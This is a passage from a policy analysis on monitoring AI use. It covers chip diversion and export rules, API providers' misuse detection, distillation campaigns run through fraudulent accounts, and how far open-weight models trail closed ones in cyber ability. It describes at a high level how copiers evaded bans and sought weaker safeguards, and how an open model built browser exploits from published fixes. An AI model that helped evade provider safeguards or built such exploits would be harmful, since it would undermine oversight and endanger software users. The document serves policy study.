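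Such a gap doesn't prove smuggling. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that trade figures never match exactly and that the customs category includes ordinary servers, which companies may sell to China freely. Their evidence for AI chips is the price: servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each after a steep rise in 2026, far more than ordinary servers cost. Some Taiwanese-made chips may also have reached China under the January rule, but that wouldn't explain expensive servers arriving through third countries, because BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for re-exports.

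Nanos and colleagues estimate a minimum of about $11 billion for 2026 from the public statistics alone. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers. With eight chips per server, a common design, that makes 220,000 chips and about a third of a gigawatt. The public figures for 2026 therefore account for only about a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest must come from other years, other routes or the firm's private data, which outsiders can't examine. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source.

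Estimates of missing chips are also very sensitive to small errors in the totals. Suppose factories shipped chips drawing 20 gigawatts, all to lawful buyers. If analysts overlooked 5 percent of the installed chips, one gigawatt would seem to be missing. The finding that chips are missing is fairly convincing, because trade data, prices and supply-chain counts all support it. The exact amount is much less certain, and Nanos and colleagues give a minimum without a range.

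Comparing totals can show that chips are missing, but finding out who took them requires an investigation, which begins with a suspicion. The best-known recent case concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and adds that some of the chips may have gone to China.

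Sending restricted chips to China without a licence was already illegal, but BIS had long treated renting them out as outside its rules. The November rule nevertheless includes claims about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. A count of past violations would therefore depend on which reading the courts accept.

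Investigations and prosecutions can't show the rate of chip diversion, just as ordinary tax audits can't show the rate of misreporting. If cases rose from ten one year to thirty the next, the cause could be more smuggling or more enforcement.

An authority could estimate the share of chips that are missing, though it couldn't measure a comparable rate for private AI use. Manufacturers know which chips they sold and to whom, so inspectors could draw a random sample from sales records. If they looked for 1,000 chips and couldn't find 50, the estimated share missing would be 5 percent, plus or minus about 1.4 points. The true margin of error would be wider, because chips disappear by the rack rather than one at a time. Inspectors would need permission to enter foreign data centres, unless chips could report their own location. Either method would show inspectors where the chips were, but not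 who was renting them.

### Supporters and critics of the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as bringing the treatment of remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. The argument is strong but incomplete. A language model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is as capable as one trained on the same chips in Shenzhen, so a control on shipments alone mainly affects where the data centre is located.

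Lawyers who advise the industry accept that logic more readily than the details. Morrison Foerster expects major implications for a broad set of companies and advises them to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites in particular. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, but the rule took effect before the comment period began. Derek Johnson notes that the Commerce Department used a procedure that avoids much of the normal consultation. BIS also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. To enforce the rule, BIS must now interpret terms that others chose, such as "linked".

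A common worry is that BIS lacks the capacity to enforce the rule. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises this concern, along with the choice of countries and the cost of compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology had already warned of enforcement problems with H200 sales to China. Processing applications is the easier part, because applicants identify themselves. Finding a data centre in a third country that should have applied and didn't takes investigators, local cooperation and time. To encourage that cooperation, the rule exposes countries that tolerate evasion to possible import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. This pressure could work on a government that wants American chips, but it falls far short of the agreement between countries that Heim and colleagues thought necessary.

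One cost to providers is checking customers. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expected a bill on the same subject to require closer investigation of customers and documents for each transaction, and the November rule calls for similar diligence. Much of this cost is the same for small and large customers, so providers may turn away small foreign companies whose ownership is expensive to trace, including innocent ones.

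The other part is lost business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure doesn't separate Chinese customers, whom the rule was meant to affect, from others affected by the new licences for five countries, so critics can cite it as harm and supporters as success. The count also covers only about two weeks, and delayed contracts may still go ahead.

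Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro held back servers already on order, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. This quick response shows a strength of a chokepoint with few companies in it. The suppliers had a great deal to lose, and they stopped deliveries without waiting for BIS to catch anyone. Norwegian crypto investors, who risked only small penalties, responded much less to being visible.

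Chinese companies can also move to places the rule doesn't cover. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more models at home and run them abroad. That would fit the threshold, since running a model is easier to spread over many small sites than training one. Where developers used Chinese chips for the training, American suppliers would no longer see it at all.

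Another gap is inside the United States. A chip that never leaves the country is not an export, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet, including chips on American soil. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, but it still needed Senate approval, and in December Nanos and colleagues listed it among future legislation. According to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, such a law would probably hold back foreign adversaries but also limit AI development in the United States. Those limits would fall largely on American cloud providers, which so far have had to worry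 mainly about the chips they send abroad.

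## API access: what model providers see and disclose

Every prompt sent through an API, and every answer, passes through the model provider's systems. Like a cloud provider, the company can record who holds an account, how they pay and how much they use, but it can usually read the prompts and answers too. A cloud provider might know that a customer ran a thousand chips for a week, while a model provider might know that the customer asked the model to write a convincing letter from a bank. The tax equivalent is an employer that knows how its workers spend their wages as well as how much it pays them.

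Model providers search these records for misuse and publish some of what they find. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse of its Claude models, says leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, partners and public sources. Some cases therefore begin with an outside tip, and the company might never have found them from its own logs.

### Gaps in the logs

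An API account may belong to a middleman rather than the person using the model. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so some customers there use proxy services, which open accounts in bulk under false names and resell the access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed together requests from unrelated customers. The provider can therefore have a complete log of the requests from such accounts without knowing who made them.

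Account records sometimes identify a victim of theft instead of the person using the account. An API key is a code that software sends with each request to identify its account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. During that time, the account records would have pointed to the key's rightful owner.

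Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers after responding. The provider can still run automatic checks while it handles a request, but an investigator can't read the conversation a month later.

Even a complete log may look harmless. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps in which Claude played invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operator's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money. Other companies' models suggested replies and made profile pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI typically combine it with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models. Each provider may therefore see only one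 part of a scheme and have no reason to suspect the rest.

A provider occasionally learns about the rest of an operation because users write about it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian influence campaign in Latin America whose operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material with its models. The reports described a front organisation that presented itself as a research platform. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the organisation's local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators may have exaggerated their success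 to please their superior, and OpenAI couldn't have checked that from the conversations alone. They had disguised their location because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to the authorities.

### Copying through fraudulent accounts

Providers have published more detailed figures on copying than on any other misuse of API access. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with Claude. The companies used Claude's answers to improve their own models, a practice called distillation.

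That works out at about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer's software could easily produce. The prompts could look innocent too. Anthropic's example is a request for careful data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. The behaviour of the accounts as a group revealed the campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts, for instance, shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests, and technical details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

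Splitting API requests among many accounts hides less than splitting rented computing among data centres with different owners, because one company can compare all the accounts. The proxy services partly avoided this by spreading their accounts across Anthropic's own API and outside cloud platforms.

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic shared technical details with other AI developers, cloud providers and "relevant authorities," but it didn't say how long any of the campaigns had run before it noticed them.

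The February bans didn't stop the copying. By September, Anthropic had linked further campaigns to seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
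| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| SenseTime | None | No total given |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. The two totals can't show how fast copying grew, because they cover different periods and Anthropic strengthened its detection software in between. A rise in detected chip smuggling is just as ambiguous.

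The copiers also moved when Anthropic acted against them. After it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the requests quickly shifted to a second group. Zhipu's staff switched from Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic probably learned about the move to a rival only because Zhipu used Claude to grade the rival model's answers.

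Anthropic now makes some users prove their identity, for example when an account seems to be reselling Claude, and bans those who don't. Banks check customers before opening an account, but Anthropic checks only after something looks suspicious. Its check may also miss front companies. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. To catch such a company, a model provider would have to trace who owns its customers, which is also the hardest part of the new chip rule for data centres.

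### The account that OpenAI didn't report

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. ChatGPT is a consumer service, not an API, but its provider holds the same kind of record. The case shows what can happen after a provider detects something.

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system flagged the shooter's account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered both a ban and a referral to the police. They banned the account but didn't refer it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm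 police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that the Canadian police first heard from OpenAI after the shooting.

OpenAI had detected the account months in advance, but the information never reached anyone outside the company who could act on it. The German broadcaster DW quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria and no longer requires a user to mention a target, a method and a time before it considers a referral. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account today.

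Reviewers see many violent conversations, and most of the people who write them presumably never attack anyone, so it is easy to judge the decision too harshly in hindsight. The police might also have found no grounds to act in June 2025, but they could have compared the account with anything else they knew about the person, which OpenAI's reviewers couldn't do.

### Detected cases and the undetected share

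Misuse reports show that providers can detect some misuse, even by people who try hard to hide it, but not how much they miss. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or for similar purposes. That figure covers only the attackers Anthropic caught. If its software is better at recognising malware than, say, the planning of an attack, the share among all attackers would be lower.

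Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel, not as typical. The companies it names for copying are all Chinese, whereas Google (2026), summarising Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes frequent copying attempts by private companies "all over the world." Both may be right about their own customers, but a reader's idea of where copying attempts come from would depend on which account they read.

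Outsiders can't check these accounts because only the provider has the logs. Competitors provide the closest thing to a second report. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers, which fits Anthropic's account of the same company. Anthropic also got help from industry partners who had seen some of the same activity. This overlap makes the accusations more credible, although the American developers share an interest in having governments act against Chinese rivals.

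In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI initially detected only one of the attacker's two known ChatGPT accounts. Its system for recognising banned users hadn't connected the second account with the first, and O'Leary says the company found it only after the attacker's name became public. One person is too few to give a detection rate, but the method is sound. An authority could start with people it knows from other evidence to have misused AI, and ask each provider whether it had noticed them. Like a tax audit, this would find only cases that left some other trace.

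### Duties to check and report

Few laws require a model provider to tell a government about a customer. US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but not to search for it. The EU's AI Act and a California law require developers of the most powerful models to report certain serious incidents, but a suspicious account isn't in itself such an incident. Since 2023, China has more broadly required providers of public generative AI services to keep records and report to the authorities when they discover a user breaking the law.

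Identity checks are mostly voluntary too. The American proposal of 2024 concerned cloud computing, and there seems to be no federal equivalent for API access. Sanctions law gives companies a reason to check names, because it forbids them to serve certain people, but it doesn't require them to identify every customer. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but, as AsiaOne reported that month, would exclude access through websites, apps and APIs. A foreigner who used a Chinese model through an API would therefore not appear in any export licence application.

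Canada is considering the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34). According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), if a user told a chatbot that they intended to kill or seriously hurt someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. It would not have to report the user to the police. Operators would have to keep records of their compliance and publish safety plans, which DLA Piper contrasts with a duty to report incidents. The text of the bill, published by the Parliament of Canada, requires every regulated service to keep the records needed to determine whether it is complying.

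A new Digital Safety Commission could also issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers. Guidance wouldn't require companies to report, but it might make their thresholds for doing so more alike. In September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It wasn't clear whether he meant C-34 or another bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). C-34 was still in committee on December 5, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

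API access therefore does very well on the first of the four steps from a record to its use, because it produces an unusually rich record. How long a provider keeps that record depends largely on its own policy and contracts. Outside China, sending it to a government is mostly voluntary, and the public rarely learns what an agency did with it.

### The provider's interests

An employer usually has a good reason to report wages in full, because it can deduct them from its taxable profit. A model provider has a less reliable incentive to report its customers. Reporting one may cost the provider revenue, and a large business customer is worth much more than a single subscriber.

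When somebody copies a model, however, the provider is the victim and has a strong reason to look for it, which may partly explain why the counts of copied exchanges are so detailed. Anthropic also uses the counts to argue for export controls, a policy it favours, on the grounds that large-scale copying requires advanced chips. These motives don't make the counts wrong, but a regulator shouldn't expect providers to put equal effort into finding misuse that harms only other people.

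The Tumbler Ridge decision was a difficult judgement, and money probably doesn't explain it, since one ChatGPT account is worth almost nothing to OpenAI. An employer copies a number from its payroll, and the tax authority decides whether anything is wrong. A model provider could only do the same by sending the government every conversation, so it has to decide for itself which ones matter, and two careful providers may decide differently.

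Looking for misuse can also hurt a provider. OpenAI apologised for a decision it faced only because it had flagged the attacker's account. DLA Piper warns that the safety plans under C-34 could become a guide for class actions against the companies that publish them. A duty to report only what a provider finds would make this problem worse, because a provider could easily avoid reporting by not looking. A regulator could reduce the problem by also requiring a minimum standard of detection, or by protecting providers that report in good faith.

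### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their worst thoughts, so a report about a conversation can reveal far more than a wage form. It can also expose people who never chose the provider. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude. One came from an engineer who thought they were using Moonshot's model and revealed internal code and live passwords from several Chinese companies. Anthropic's investigators could read this material only because Moonshot had forwarded it.

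An Epoch Times article criticising the bill argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue will shape how chatbot companies act as intermediaries between users and the police. Such a company would probably report too much, because it could be fined for failing to report but would face little penalty for a mistaken report. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill involves, and explains that a search law may intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary.

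Providers could make many mistaken reports. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning serious violence, and its software flags 99 percent of those 500 and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 495 dangerous people and about 500,000 harmless ones, or roughly a thousand mistakes for every correct warning. Human reviewers can remove many of the mistakes, but only by reading the conversations.

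Supporters of reporting can answer that much of this intrusion already takes place. OpenAI's software and staff had examined the attacker's account before anyone considered telling the police. This answer is only partly convincing, since the police, unlike a software company, can search a home or make an arrest. Limiting what providers send would address the objection better. A model provider could follow the warrant rule that Heim and colleagues propose for most cloud records, with an exception for an urgent threat to life.

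Reports on some kinds of misuse could leave out conversations. Anthropic traced much of the copying through payment methods, internet addresses and the timing of requests, so a routine report on unusually large or linked groups of accounts wouldn't need to include the text. That would be much more like a bank's report to the tax authority. Such a report would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, where the warning sign was what one person wrote.

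## Open-weight models on private hardware: what measurements show

A model provider can report only on conversations that pass through its computers, and conversations with an open-weight model that people run on their own hardware don't. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the handset. A farmer can use the model this way without anyone else knowing.

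Running an open-weight model on private hardware is the closest AI equivalent of earning cash income, and in one respect it is even harder to detect. A cash payment involves two people, so a customer who paid for a new kitchen could tell an inspector about it. When someone runs a model alone, nobody else is involved unless the output reaches them, and even the target of a fraudulent message usually can't tell which model wrote it.

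A government can also bring hidden income under a reporting rule later, as Denmark did with crypto trading, but a developer can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible", because users can copy the weights, pass them on and run them where nobody monitors them. The capability available in private can therefore rise but not fall. Even if every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, people could still run the best model published so far and train it further.

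### The traces that remain

Download records don't reliably show how many machines run an open-weight model. Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, distributes GLM-5.3 through Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Hugging Face can log the account or internet address behind each download, but users can copy the file, so one download may supply a thousand machines. One machine may also download the file many times, for instance whenever an automated system restarts from scratch. And many people try a model briefly and never use it again.

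A hardware seller knows who bought a graphics card or a server, but the same hardware can run games, scientific simulations or AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, but these national figures can't show which models the chips run either.

Electricity use is an even weaker signal. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a server with eight advanced chips draws about 12 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of ten American homes. A utility might notice that load in a house but not in an office building. A single graphics card draws less power than an electric kettle.

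An investigator who combined these records could identify people and organizations that probably run a large model. These would include many universities, hospitals and software firms, and the records wouldn't show what any of them used the model for.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Anyone can test what these models are able to do, even though private use of them can't be counted. The capabilities of the best downloadable model set a rough upper limit on what users could be doing in private. Researchers usually express that limit as a lag behind *closed* models, whose developers don't release the weights.

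Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. He then found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high:

lag = day the open weights appeared − first day a closed model reached that score.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model at the beginning of December 2026, scored 337. Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, so the lag was 64 days. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

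The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it drops, so the lag on a given date may differ from the time defenders had to prepare. A defender preparing for attackers with the abilities of Fable 5.1 had 64 days, because those abilities became available for download on November 4. The later figure of 93 days better describes how far open developers had fallen behind by December. Raschka gives longer lags at release for other well-known open models: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model.

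The measured lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is longer for hacking than for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the research group's estimates, gives an average lag of four months for general ability in early 2026 but six to seven months for cyber ability. The second figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared GLM-5.3, then the top open model on the group's cyber index, with earlier closed models.

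Timing explains part of the difference between three months and six to seven. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared nineteen days after Barry's estimate, so the two figures describe different models. They also describe different abilities, which improve at different speeds. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed, which left open developers with more catching up to do.

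The lag on hacking also depends on the kind of test. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on 70 tasks that each tested a particular hacking skill. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the model got only as far as one almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

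| Measured by | What the tests covered | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Separate hacking skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber ability overall | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

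Public tests may overstate what open models can do. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but this explains the difference only if open developers do it more than closed ones. AISI, however, thinks its own results slightly understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

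Raschka points out that closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. That would put open developers further behind than they look, but it wouldn't give outside defenders more time unless they had access to those models. A government deciding how quickly to prepare should probably plan for the shortest lag in the table.

A lag in months doesn't show how much less an open model can do. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, estimated this with data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. For closed models that length has doubled every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, they can therefore do tasks

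2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open models can. When the best closed model manages 12 hours, the best open one should manage about seven. For many jobs that makes no difference. Open models' task length has doubled faster, every 3.9 months, and if both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Two trends fitted to a few models are a poor basis for such a forecast, though, and Mozilla itself observes that the gap resets with every round of releases.

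### Memory and hardware

These lags apply only to people with the hardware to run the model. To answer quickly, a computer has to keep all the model's parameters in fast memory, so the minimum it needs is

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). The model's page on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, lists a format that takes one byte for each parameter. The model therefore needs

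753 × 10⁹ × 1 byte = 753 gigabytes (GB),

and some extra memory for the text it is working on.

The largest consumer graphics cards have 32 GB, so holding the parameters alone would take 24 of them. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, at 80 GB each, has 640 GB and is also too small. Eight H200s, at 141 GB each, have 1,128 GB, which is enough.

Users can compress the model to about half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality. It then needs around 377 GB of memory and fits on the H100 server or on a workstation with 512 GB. The workstation costs far less but runs the model slowly. GLM-5.3 uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, a design known as a mixture of experts. This reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next piece may need different parameters.

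Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much larger. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2,800 GB and would need three H200 servers. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need two.

| Hardware | Memory | What it can run | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer graphics card | Up to 32 GB | A compressed model of up to about 60 billion parameters | The shop, for the purchase |
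| Workstation or single server | Roughly 100 to 1,100 GB | GLM-5.3 | The hardware seller, for the purchase |
| Rented cluster | As much as the customer pays for | Kimi K3 without compression | The cloud provider, for the rental |

The AI servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost roughly $400,000 each. Few individuals could afford one, but a medium-sized company or a successful criminal group could. The November rule on remote access to chips wouldn't cover a machine of this size, because eight H200s have about 1 percent of the computing power at which the rule requires a licence.

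Epoch AI's latest estimate for household computers, from August 2025, found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of any kind "within a year or less". In the sixteen months since, both small models and the largest ones have improved a great deal, and it isn't obvious which have improved faster.

The study *Intelligence per Watt*, summarised by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*, compared small local models with a leading cloud model on everyday questions. The best local model did at least as well as the cloud model on 23.2 percent of the questions in 2023 and 71.3 percent in 2025. A newer figure of 89 percent isn't comparable, because it allows a different local model for each question.

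Small models' performance on everyday questions is a good guide to how many users could leave the cloud, but not to the danger, because the questions that worry a regulator are more likely to be among those that small models still get wrong. Regulators therefore probably miss a large amount of ordinary use on consumer hardware and a smaller amount of use on single servers, which run more capable models.

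### Open models on other people's servers

Some GLM-5.3 users rent a server from a cloud provider and install the model themselves. The provider has its usual billing records but doesn't normally see the prompts. A rental of eight chips is also far too small to attract attention.

Other users send their requests to a hosting company that runs the open model for many customers. The model's page on Hugging Face lists this option alongside instructions for running the model locally. The host is a third party that handles every prompt and answer, so it could keep the same records as the provider of a closed model.

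There are many such hosts, however, and each holds only part of the record. Anthropic could connect thousands of fraudulent accounts because they all used its models. Scientific American suggests that publishing Kimi K3's weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's computers. Each new host would then have a separate record, and a customer banned by one could go to another that may not know about the ban.

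Cost still keeps many people using hosting companies rather than their own hardware. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it resembled. A server costs $400,000, as much as nearly 9,000 runs with GLM-5.2, so buying one makes sense only for someone who uses it constantly or has a strong reason for privacy.

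A regulator that wanted better coverage could therefore start by regulating the hosts. This would cover many occasional users of the largest models, but it would also give users more reason to move to private hardware. The users most willing to pay for the move might be those the regulator most wanted to monitor.

### Figures on use

Most figures on the use of open models come from companies that users go through to reach the model, so they cover only hosted use. They would be the same whether use on private hardware was a small fraction of hosted use or many times larger.

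In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the chief executive of Kong says that use of open models surged over a single quarter because the best closed models were "too expensive." Kong's software manages traffic between companies and the models they use, so its customers are among the users most likely to have records. An investor in the same article expects open models to eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries, but even if that is right, it wouldn't show how many of those queries ran on the companies' own machines.

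Closed services are much easier to study than models run on private hardware. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a tool for exploring ChatGPT use that draws on data about 8.3 million messages. Nobody can collect a similar sample from private computers without their owners' help. Public counts on Hugging Face measure interest in a model, or at most downloads, so they can't replace such a sample.

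A good survey could probably estimate how many households and firms run models locally, since the Norwegian crypto survey suggests that people will admit things to researchers that they leave off a tax return. It would be almost useless for measuring serious misuse, because the people involved are too few to turn up in a sample and have strong reasons to lie. There seems to be no published estimate of the share of all AI use that takes place on private hardware.

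### Time for defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a chance to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to extend that time by initially giving its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

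Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues conclude that defenders' head start is over, because GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks by itself and its safeguards are easy to bypass. Defenders had less than five months between the first model that could do this and a downloadable one. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this conclusion, but AISI's tests of earlier Chinese open models also found that safeguards offered little resistance.

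Whether five months was enough depends on how many of the weaknesses defenders had removed from people's computers by August, not on how many they had found. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how an attacker can learn about a weakness by studying a published fix before it reaches users' machines. In an offline test, GLM-5.3 used published fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome. Their result suggests that readiness is better measured by how many people still run software with a known weakness on the day an open model becomes able to exploit it than by the lag alone.

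The lag has also been shrinking, at least on cyber, which supports people who think it is too short. AISI measured it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and at four to seven months by July 2026. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that limiting access to closed models could no longer keep such cyber abilities from malicious users. If he is right, careful monitoring of API customers protects the public only against attackers who need the latest model or don't bother to switch to an open-weight one.

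But success in a test isn't the same as harm. The Firefox attack works only if the attacker also gets people to visit a prepared website, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* GLM-5.2 stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated company network, even though the network had no active defenders. GLM-5.3 is more capable and may get further, but a real attacker also has to choose a target, avoid detection and turn access into money.

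These extra steps help an overseer because third parties can report some of them. A bank may notice the stolen money, and a hosting company may receive complaints about the website. A missing record of the model's use therefore matters less than it would if the model could do the whole job. This argument weakens as models take over more of the steps.

There is little evidence on actual harm, and it arrived late. In early October, Stewart pointed to Epoch AI data in which cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. At about the same time, Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed" since the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", followed later that month. On October 30, Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and conceded that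 "fine" might be the wrong word for what was coming.

The evidence from both the quiet months and October is inconclusive. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only a few weeks when the first judgements appeared, and victims often discover a break-in long after it happens. A rise in disclosures may also mean that defenders are finding more weaknesses. Since nobody records private use, investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or none.

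### Concentration and outside scrutiny

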